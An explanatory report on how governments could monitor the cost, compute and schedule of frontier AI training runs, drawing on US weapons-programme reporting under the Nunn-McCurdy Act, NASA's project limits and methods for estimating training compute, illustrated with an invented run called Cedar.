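# Cost and schedule monitoring of frontier AI training runs

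## What is a cost and schedule report on a training run?

A cost and schedule report on a training run is a document in which an AI developer tells a government or another overseer what training a model will cost, how much computing it will take, and when each stage will begin and end. The US Department of Defense has sent Congress similar reports on its weapons programmes for decades. Using them for AI is a recent idea, and an AI overseer wants the figures for different reasons.

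### Stages and quantities

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust as they process data. A training run is one job, continuous or staged, in which many chips make those adjustments. It usually starts with pretraining on a huge and varied collection of text and other data, which gives the model its general knowledge. Later training includes fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

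Where a training run ends is partly a matter of convention. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of the computing used to train a model typically cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended that regulators do the same, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computing as pretraining. That advice is now dated, because improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and a cost and schedule report that stops at pretraining would miss that work.

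Three quantities describe a training run: money, dates and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out over the whole run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 such chips about half a year. In practice, chips run below their rated speed, and there is no agreed standard for counting operations, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

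### One run, several kinds of report

Suppose a developer plans a training run called Cedar (the run and all its figures are invented). On 1 January 2027 the developer files an estimate of $1 billion, 5 × 10^26 FLOP and four dated milestones, and the overseer approves it. This first approved estimate is the original baseline, which stays unchanged as a point of comparison. By spring the developer has decided to train on more data, and by summer it has decided to add even more.

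| | Original baseline, 1 January 2027 | Estimate, 1 April 2027 | Estimate, 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.00 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Pretraining starts | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Pretraining ends | 31 July 2027 | 15 August 2027 | 31 August 2027 |
| Later training ends | 31 October 2027 | 15 November 2027 | 30 November 2027 |
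| Release | 15 December 2027 | 15 December 2027 | 15 December 2027 |

A full periodic report is a complete estimate of cost, compute and schedule that the developer files at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. If Cedar's developer files one every quarter, the overseer receives every column of the table, and receives the April figures even though they changed little. The drawbacks are paperwork, much of which will repeat the previous quarter's, and a wait of up to three months to learn of a change.

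A developer must file an exception report only when an estimate has moved past a set limit since a reference point. Suppose a report is due at 15% cost growth or six months' delay, both measured from the original baseline. In April, Cedar's cost is up 8% and no milestone has slipped by more than about two weeks, so the developer files nothing. At some point before July, the estimate passes $1.15 billion and the developer must report immediately, perhaps weeks before the next quarterly filing. When no report arrives, the overseer can't tell whether Cedar is exactly on plan, is 14% over, or has passed a limit that its developer neglected to report.

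After an exception report, the overseer may accept $1.20 billion as the new plan. This is called rebaselining, and the new figure becomes the current baseline, meaning the latest approved estimate. If the overseer measures later growth from that baseline, the next 15% limit is $1.38 billion, which is 38% above the developer's original estimate.

How often a developer reports doesn't determine how detailed its reports are, so a quarterly report can be either lump-sum or itemised. A lump-sum report gives one total for a developer or a period, without a breakdown by run or activity. An itemised report breaks the total down and states how the developer estimated each figure.

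Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a real lump sum in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. That total covers every use of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts the $2.38 billion cost of serving customers and an estimated $640 million, at most, for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use together. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider cannot work out the cost of any single run from these figures. If Cedar's entire $200 million overrun had fallen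 within those six months, it would have been about 2% of the $8.95 billion.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose nearly the opposite extreme, in which each company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, in chip-hours. Each entry would record details such as the type of work, the type of chip and the model involved. The public would see what share of the computing went to each activity. Such a breakdown shows where the computing goes, but an overseer would still need a plan for each run to know whether the run had grown beyond it.

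### Entry thresholds and change thresholds

Most of the debate about thresholds in AI law concerns entry thresholds, the levels above which a model or developer has to report at all. The 15% limit on Cedar is a different kind of threshold. The best-known entry thresholds are 10^26 FLOP, from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and 10^25 FLOP, from the European Union's AI Act. Heim and Koessler call such a threshold an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and say it should not by itself decide what safeguards they need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also treats thresholds mainly as a way to decide which entities a policy covers, and calls them imperfect but necessary.

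A change threshold is a limit on cost growth or delay, such as 15% or six months, that triggers an exception report when crossed. It applies to runs that are already covered. Unlike an entry threshold, which can be a plain number of operations, it can't be used until someone has set a baseline to measure from.

Cedar's plan was 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the first day, so its growth to 6 × 10^26 crosses no entry threshold, and neither would growth to 50 × 10^26. A smaller run that grew from 8 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP would come under a 10^26 rule for the first time, but its developer might have no approved baseline on file for measuring the 30% rise. A law with only an entry threshold therefore provides little information about how a large run develops after its first notice, unless another clause requires updates.

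The wording can also lead readers to confuse a change in an entry threshold with a change in the run. Heim and Koessler discuss when regulators should lower the threshold, as better algorithms get more out of each operation, or raise it, if models near it prove harmless. In either case, the run itself may not have changed.

### Why an overseer would want the figures

The most obvious reason to collect these reports is that they arrive early. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Cedar's baseline reaches the overseer two months before pretraining and more than eleven months before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using this time for oversight. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier runs, and regulators could later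 demand a risk assessment before a run begins. According to the proposal, sharing plans would add little burden because a large run already involves a lot of internal planning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly suggested legislation requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a rule would work only if someone in government knew when training was due to start.

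An overseer can learn from Cedar's baseline that a big model is coming and roughly when, but finding out whether it will be dangerous requires tests. More compute lowers a model's error rate fairly smoothly, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which were close to useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. The same article cites research in which better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, so a given number of operations produces a more capable model each year. For this reason, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes combining several reporting triggers, including the appearance of any capability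 on a list drawn up in advance.

Those tests need time in the schedule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, and testers who learn late that a model is ready have less time to do it. Cedar's original plan left 45 days between the end of later training and release. By July, later training has slipped by a month and the release date is unchanged, so only 15 days remain. A six-month delay threshold would miss this, because no single milestone has moved far. The full periodic report includes both dates, but readers must calculate the gap themselves.

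Dates would matter for another reason under Amodei's proposals, which include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. Somebody would have to record the day the wait begins.

Developers may also promise to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should limit the rate at which AI improves so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic had acted on this by 30 November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (the match between a system's behaviour and human intentions) (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company will extend the delay if it is not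 satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the schedule had changed. No outsider had seen the November date, and none will see pretraining start. The post concedes that the schedule probably did change, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Still, the company is the only source for both the plan and the departure from it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made the general point in September, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

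A baseline would partly answer this complaint. If Anthropic had filed its November date with an overseer in the summer, the move to January would be on record. But the filing would not show what the chips did in the meantime. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. He therefore wants companies to report regularly on how they use all their compute, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

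### Waste control and AI oversight

Cost and schedule reports usually exist to protect public money. A government that buys a weapon pays for the overruns, and its legislature wants to know about them early enough to fix or cancel the programme. Bad news in such a report means a higher cost or a later delivery than planned.

A private developer spends its own and its investors' money, so a safety overseer has little reason to mind if some of it is wasted. Cedar's cost and compute both grew by 20%, so the price held steady at about $2 per 10^18 FLOP and the developer is simply building something bigger. If the cost had risen by the same amount with compute unchanged, the developer would have paid more for the same run, which is a problem for an auditor but hardly a safety matter. If chip prices fell, the developer might train with 30% more compute on the original $1 billion. An official watching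 for waste would welcome this, and the run would not trigger a cost threshold, even though it would have outgrown its plan by more than Cedar did.

Similarly, a limit on delay misses a run that starts three months early, even though an early start leaves less time for testers and anyone preparing safeguards. An overseer who borrows change thresholds from defence would therefore need to apply them to compute as well as cost, and to dates that move in either direction. Delays are still worth tracking because a stalled run can indicate a technical or security problem, but in AI a run that is larger or earlier than planned may matter more than one that is late.

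Both investors and safety overseers have already read about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus listed it among the risk factors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The two groups can use the same figures but will want different alarms.

Does a change threshold detect a training budget that grows in many small steps, when a single total would hide the growth? Where it doesn't, would a full periodic report do better?

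## How do annual and exception reports work for US weapons programmes?

The US Department of Defense has used annual and exception reports together. Every year it sent Congress a full report on each major weapons programme, with shorter reports in between when an estimate had changed enough. The law behind the annual reports expired with those for fiscal year 2023. A separate law, the Nunn-McCurdy Act, requires an exception report when a weapon's unit cost grows by more than a set percentage, and large growth can end the programme. The Nunn-McCurdy limits remain in force and have been used long enough to have a track record.

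### The Selected Acquisition Report

The annual report is the Selected Acquisition Report. Its rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, applied to "major defense acquisition programs", the Pentagon's costliest class of project. The threshold was expected spending of $300 million on research and development or $1.8 billion on procurement, in 1990 dollars. In September 2023, the Pentagon sent Congress reports on 75 major programmes and on 20 others that cost as much but used a faster acquisition route, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Submits Selected Acquisition Reports to Congress* (2023).

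The first report of each fiscal year was the complete one, due within 30 days of the President's budget. For each programme, the Pentagon had to give:

- the current and original baselines, each with an analysis of its risks
- the latest cost and unit cost, with their history back to December 2001
- the main schedule and technical risks
- once development was under way, the cost of the weapon over its whole life, including operation and support

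Shorter reports followed within 45 days of the end of each later quarter. They covered the number of weapons on order, current costs, the largest contracts, and the reasons for any change since the previous report. In practice, these were exception reports. The Pentagon could leave out a programme if it had already reported on it that fiscal year and, since then, both measures of unit cost had risen by less than 15% and no milestone had slipped by six months.

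Suppose an annual report put a weapon's unit cost at $100 million. A rise to $114 million by the summer would not require another report that year, because it would be below the 15% threshold. The next annual report would give the new figure, and the next 15% would be measured from $114 million. Because this rolling comparison measures change from the previous report rather than from a fixed baseline, the unit cost could rise 14% a year and reach $148 million in three years without requiring a quarterly report. Congress would still have learned of the growth, because every annual report showed the original baseline and the cost history alongside the latest estimate.

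A summary in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes the test as growth or delay "in the last quarter". The statute is a little stricter because it measures from the last report of the fiscal year, which could be nine months earlier. Three quarterly rises of 5% would therefore trigger a report.

Congress loosened this test three times in the 1980s. Under the 1982 law, the Pentagon could skip a programme only if its cost, performance and schedule had not changed at all. A 1984 amendment allowed a change of up to 5% in total cost and a delay of up to three months. Congress extended the permitted delay to six months in 1986, and in 1989 it replaced the 5% test with the 15% rise in unit cost. The 5% test had covered falls in total cost as well as rises, including rises caused by a decision to buy more weapons. Under the 1989 wording,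 neither a fall in cost nor a bigger order at the same unit price requires a report.

### The Nunn-McCurdy limits

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy led the effort to pass the act in 1982, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, McCurdy expected the prospect of bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its higher price. Senator John Tower, then chair of the Armed Services Committee, compared reports that arrive after the overrun to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

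The act relies on two measures. Program acquisition unit cost is the total for development, procurement and any construction the weapon needs, divided by the number of units. Procurement unit cost is the procurement total alone, divided by the number of units. The limits, from the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*, apply to both:

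| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical breach | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Crossing any one of these limits on either measure is a breach. The percentages exclude inflation, which counted towards a breach until 1994.

Both laws set a 15% threshold, but it is measured from different starting points. A programme whose unit cost rose 8% in one year and 8% in the next would never have to file a quarterly report under the rolling test, but its unit cost would be almost 17% above its current baseline, which is a significant breach.

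Each programme manager sends a unit cost report every quarter to the acquisition chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force, and must send one immediately if there is reasonable cause to suspect a breach. If the service confirms a breach, it has 45 days to notify Congress, counted from the end of the quarter or, for a mid-quarter warning, from the manager's report. Under this act, Congress therefore sees only the exceptions, while Pentagon officials see the whole series of estimates.

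For a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to send Congress a report, which includes the reasons for the cost growth, the change in the quantity on order, and the steps it will take to control the cost. If the report does not arrive, the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* bars the Pentagon from committing money to the programme's major contracts until Congress has had the report for 30 days of continuous session.

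A critical breach has heavier consequences. The Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and estimate what the programme would cost as it stands, what it would cost with looser requirements, and what an alternative would cost. The Secretary must then terminate the programme unless he or she certifies to Congress, within 60 days of the report's due date, that:

- the programme is essential to national security
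- no cheaper alternative would do the job
- the new cost estimate is reasonable
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control further growth

A programme that survives must restructure. It also loses its latest milestone approval, which lets it proceed to the next stage, and must obtain it again.

Since 2009, the default after a critical breach has been to terminate the programme, but this seldom happens. As of 2016, the Congressional Research Service counted only two programmes that had ended this way, a presidential helicopter and a military radio. Before the 2009 rule, the Pentagon had cancelled a naval missile defence programme in 2001 and an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 after breaches.

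Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, went through the whole procedure in 2024. In January the Air Force notified Congress that the missile's unit cost had grown by at least 37% since 2020. By July the mandatory review had put the programme's cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, with most of the growth in the launch facilities and command centres. The Pentagon certified Sentinel as essential, withdrew its milestone approval and ordered a restructuring. The January notice triggered the review, but its figure was far below the growth the review found.

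### How a new baseline could hide growth

A percentage limit on cost growth depends on the baseline, which the Pentagon could reset for more than 20 years. The original act measured growth from a programme's first Selected Acquisition Report or the previous year's annual report, whichever was later, so any programme more than a year or so old was compared only with the previous year's report. In 1994 Congress switched to a baseline that the Pentagon prepares before each major milestone. This was an improvement because growth that accumulated over several years could now count towards the limit. But the Pentagon could still reset the baseline at each milestone, so a programme that reached one 14% over its estimate could begin the next stage with its measured growth back at zero.

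Congress closed most of this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, which added the limits of 30% and 50% over the original baseline. According to the Pentagon's figures, 11 programmes with no breach under the old rules had a significant breach under the new ones. Each programme's costs must have grown by at least 30% since its original baseline while staying within 15% of its current one. These programmes are the clearest evidence in the Nunn-McCurdy record that rebaselining had kept substantial cost growth out of exception reports. The first set of annual reports after the change listed 36 programmes in breach of at least one limit.

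Pentagon policy forbids revising a current baseline to avoid a breach, but allows a revision at a milestone, after a fully funded restructuring, after a breach, or when the old baseline has become impractical to achieve. A programme that rebaselines at the right moments can therefore grow by up to 30% over its original baseline before it must send Congress an exception report. The Pentagon may also revise the original baseline after a critical breach. The annual report had to show both the first estimate and the revised one, which helped prevent confusion.

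### Fewer units, higher unit cost

Both Nunn-McCurdy measures divide cost by quantity, so a smaller order can cause a breach even if each weapon gets cheaper. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 of the first type of Small Diameter Bomb, then decided it needed only 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but program acquisition unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach, because development costs were spread over about half as many bombs. Fixed costs of roughly $166 million would produce this increase, since they come to $6,900 a bomb on the larger order and $13,200 on the smaller.

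The upgrade of the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft had a similar breach in 2013. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that its program acquisition unit cost was 22.5% over the current baseline, mainly because the Air Force had cut the number of aircraft from 31 to 24. If the total cost had stayed the same, that cut would have raised the unit cost by 29%. Congress therefore received an exception report even though, if the baseline assumed 31 aircraft, the programme's total cost had fallen by about 5%.

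In the same set of reports, by contrast, the expected total cost of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, rose by $788 million. This was mainly because of an order for 30,758 additional kits, and it works out at about $25,600 per extra kit. The increase was not a breach because the unit cost had stayed within its limits.

Tracking unit cost makes some sense for a weapons buyer, because Congress may be happy to buy more of something at a fair price, but it would make much less sense for training runs. The closest equivalent of a unit is an arithmetic operation, so the unit cost of a run would be its dollars per FLOP. Cedar's price per operation did not change as the run grew, so the run could grow tenfold without a breach. An AI overseer who copied the Nunn-McCurdy formula would therefore miss growth in the total number of operations, the quantity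 that matters most for safety.

Congress has only partly fixed the quantity problem. Since 2012, a programme with a critical breach can keep its milestone approval if the breach came from a genuine decision to buy a different number of units. Excluding the effect of that change, its unit cost must also have grown by no more than 5% over the current baseline or 10% over the original. The Pentagon must still report the breach.

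Managers can also change the quantity they plan to buy to stay under a limit that is meant to inform Congress. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and that the programme manager said this was to avoid a critical breach. A smaller order normally raises unit cost, so the saving presumably came from which helicopters the Marines dropped.

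Averages across a large programme can also hide cost growth in one part of it. The procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9% and 24.0% since the 2008 budget, but neither rise caused a breach because the limits applied to the class as a whole. Since fiscal year 2009, Congress has allowed the Pentagon to designate parts of a programme for separate reporting, and the Congressional Research Service suggested doing this for each carrier. An AI developer that reported one figure for a family of models could similarly hide cost growth in a single training run.

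### Whether the warnings come early enough

Breaches have become rarer, falling from an average of about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service's earlier report lists several possible reasons for the decline, including tighter budgets, better estimates, fewer new programmes and the cancellation of troubled ones. It adds that few analysts credit the act itself.

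Programme costs have kept changing even though there have been fewer breaches. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares the estimates each year whether or not a programme has breached a limit. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 46 of 72 major programmes had become more expensive since the previous assessment, by a combined $122.08 billion. Another 16 had become cheaper, by a combined $47.3 billion, and ten had not changed. A single total for all 72 would have shown only the difference between the increases and the decreases.

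Crossing the lower limit, which counts as a significant breach, does not seem to give early warning of most critical breaches. Of the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 were critical and 13 significant. Only six programmes appear more than once on the Pentagon's list for those years, so at least 18 of the 24 critical breaches had no earlier breach on the list, although some of those programmes may have had one before 2007. Cost estimates often jump when someone redoes them, and one jump can cross both limits.

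Breaches also tend to come late in a programme's life. Most cost growth has happened during development, but 20 of the 37 breaches came during production. Cuts to orders explain some of these. In other cases, the growth began in development and took years to reach 15% or 30%. By production, the Pentagon has already spent the development money and has less freedom to change the design.

From the day a manager first suspects a critical breach, it can take 255 days for the Secretary's certification to reach Congress, or 285 if the breach falls in the quarter of the annual report. In 1983, the certification had to reach Congress within 97 days of the end of the quarter. By 2016 that limit had grown to 195 days, or 225 in the annual-report quarter. Some analysts want Congress notified as soon as an internal report crosses a cost threshold. The Pentagon objects that early signs can be wrong and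 that senior officials need time to cut costs before they declare a breach. Both objections are fair, but the second amounts to asking for a delay in which the breach might disappear.

An unrealistic baseline delays the warning further. Gary Payton, an Air Force official responsible for space programmes, described the usual sequence in 2006: a low estimate leads to a low budget and a low bid, and the real cost emerges five to ten years later as a Nunn-McCurdy breach. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically received approval to enter full development too early. The Pentagon sets the original baseline at about the time of that approval. A change threshold can't compensate for a bad first estimate, and periodic reports will repeat that estimate until someone revises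 it. The risk analysis in the annual report at least gave readers a reason to doubt the estimate.

Official schedules can also understate delays. GAO reviewed 32 programmes closely and found that two had officially postponed their first usable capability by more than a year. Eight more had delayed tests or production decisions that come before that capability without changing its official date. GAO expects many of these dates to slip too. For the Columbia-class submarines, the official date had moved by six months, but the programme estimated that the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. Six programmes had no current date against which to measure a delay.

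Exception reports have sometimes been wrong or late. In September 2010, the Pentagon reported a significant breach in a programme to destroy chemical weapons, but a review by its own cost office found that the breach was critical. The Pentagon sent no December report in 2008, so Congress did not get the report of the presidential helicopter's breach until the March 2009 edition. According to the Congressional Research Service, some reports explain a breach in technical detail, while others simply attribute it to cost growth.

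The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2016 that the act had made overruns more visible to Congress. It also reported some analysts' criticism that Congress learns of a breach too late to do much about it, and noted that the limits cover only the cost of developing and buying a weapon. Operation and support can make up two-thirds or more of the lifetime cost, but growth in those costs never counts as a breach.

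### What recent laws changed

In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress voted to end the Selected Acquisition Report after fiscal year 2021. Roll Call's *Congress extends deadline to replace Pentagon oversight reports* (2021) reported that lawmakers then delayed this by two years, and cited experts who said the reports had improved oversight for more than half a century. In late 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to build a replacement by June 2023. The new system must give congressional committees access to acquisition data that the Pentagon updates at least quarterly, a requirement that, as written, moves towards full periodic reporting.

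Practice has fallen short of that. When GAO prepared its July 2026 assessment, the latest comprehensive reports were from December 2023. The Pentagon had issued none for fiscal year 2024. Officials told GAO this was because a budget request lacked the usual multi-year spending plan. GAO had to rely largely on the Pentagon's 2025 executive summaries and on figures from the programme offices. Periodic reports are useful partly because people notice when one is missing, but in this case that didn't lead the Pentagon to issue it.

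The exception rules have proved more durable. The act for fiscal year 2025 extended the Nunn-McCurdy percentages to highly sensitive classified programmes, which had been exempt. According to a note in the U.S. Code, each cost growth report on these programmes must give every major milestone's date under the original baseline, the current baseline and the current estimate, so a reader can see both recent and total delay in one document. An AI overseer could ask for the same three dates for each milestone without learning anything about a model's design.

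The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 puts groups of programmes under a single "portfolio acquisition executive", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. The rule on critical breaches was still in the code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, an unofficial copy, but it may now cover fewer programmes. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm's summary, mentions increases in "key acquisition thresholds" without naming them. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service put the entry threshold for a major programme at $525 million of research and development or $3.065 billion of procurement, in 2020 dollars. A year later, GAO gave the figures as $1 billion and $4.5 billion, in 2024 dollars. Inflation can't explain such a large increase, so the 2026 act probably raised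 the threshold. If it did, the change thresholds will no longer apply to some new programmes, even if the percentages stay the same.

### NASA's limits on single projects

Other parts of the US government have copied the approach. Intelligence agencies have had limits of 15% and 25% since 2010, and in 2015 the House passed a bill with cost and delay limits for the Department of Homeland Security. NASA's version is the most relevant to AI. NASA often builds only one spacecraft of a given design, so its limits apply to a project's total development cost rather than its unit cost. Projects expected to cost more than $250 million over their lifetime need a baseline. NASA must report to Congress if development cost is likely to exceed that baseline by 15%, or if a milestone is likely to slip by six months. If the growth exceeds 30%, NASA must stop spending on the project after 18 months unless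 Congress votes to continue it.

A project that continues gets a new baseline, and overruns measured against it leave out the earlier cost growth. NASA's 2009 baseline for the James Webb Space Telescope was about $5 billion, with a launch in 2014. In 2011 the agency replaced it with a plan for $8.8 billion and a launch in 2018. Webb launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $9.7 billion, 10% over the 2011 baseline and nearly double the original.

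## How are the compute and cost of a training run counted?

A cost overrun on a missile or a telescope is meaningful only if the old and new estimates cover the same work. For a training run, reasonable rules about which work to include can give totals for the same model that differ several-fold. Counting the operations in a given piece of work is easier, and there are two standard ways to do it.

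### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chips' rated speed, and utilisation is the share of it they achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

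The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked example, a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer can measure its utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess it. The usual range of utilisation would put this model's training compute between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

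The architecture method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a developer divides text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated data counts every time the model processes it, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens for one developer that trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times.

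If Cedar, the invented run with a plan of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had a trillion parameters, the plan would mean training on about 83 trillion tokens. The July estimate of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would mean 100 trillion. An overseer with both token counts could see that the run had grown because it was training on more tokens.

The factor of six is for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, using the full number would overstate the compute tenfold.

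The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI developers, calls the architecture method more precise and often preferable in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, because it works for any training technique and developers are less secretive about their chips than about their models and data. They would still require developers to report figures from both methods.

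### When the estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models with enough public information to try both. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. Long texts are one cause, because the simple formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. The effect is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on very long texts for only about 5% of its training, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

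Number formats can cause a larger error. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that uses the peak speed for the wrong format can miscount compute by a factor of two. The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all count an operation as one operation regardless of its precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore record up to twice as much compute on the same chips in the same time, for the same money.

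Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often calculate utilisation from the architecture. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations the architecture needs per token, then divide by the chips' peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula returns the architecture estimate. A real cross-check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' own activity logs.

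The European Commission's guidelines let developers use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For a report of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the margin runs from 3.5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26, so Cedar's entire growth would fit inside it. Using the same method each time would help a lot, because an error that inflates the old and new estimates by the same proportion leaves the percentage growth unchanged.

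Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators take the geometric mean of the two estimates, though the annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean. For estimates of 4 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, the geometric mean is 5.7 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 5.3 × 10^26. The choice of what to count affects the total much more than the choice of mean.

### Which work counts?

Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, says that training compute includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, then list exceptions.

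Erben and colleagues also include work by default. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The Forum's shorter brief mostly covers what developers may exclude.

| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Leave out if they yielded only lessons for people | Leave out | Leave out |
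| Generating synthetic data | Count, unless the data are public | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | No specific rule |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Usually leave out | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out training the reward model | Count, including the model's own attempts | No specific rule |
| Safety training | Count | Count | No exemption |
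| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | No specific rule | Leave out |
| Tolerance | 30% error overall | No itemising of techniques that together make up less than 20% | Approximations that together change the total by less than 5% |

**Discarded runs.** The Forum leaves out discarded runs because the final model doesn't explicitly include anything from them. Erben and colleagues see experiments as contributing to the field in general. Both arguments make sense for an entry threshold, where compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but they are much less convincing for a report on budget and schedule. Suppose Cedar's run fails after 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer starts again from scratch. The finished model will have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as planned, but the chips will have done 7 × 10^26, the bill will be about $1.4 billion, and the run will be about two months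 late. An overseer would need separate figures for the compute behind the final model and the compute the whole project used.
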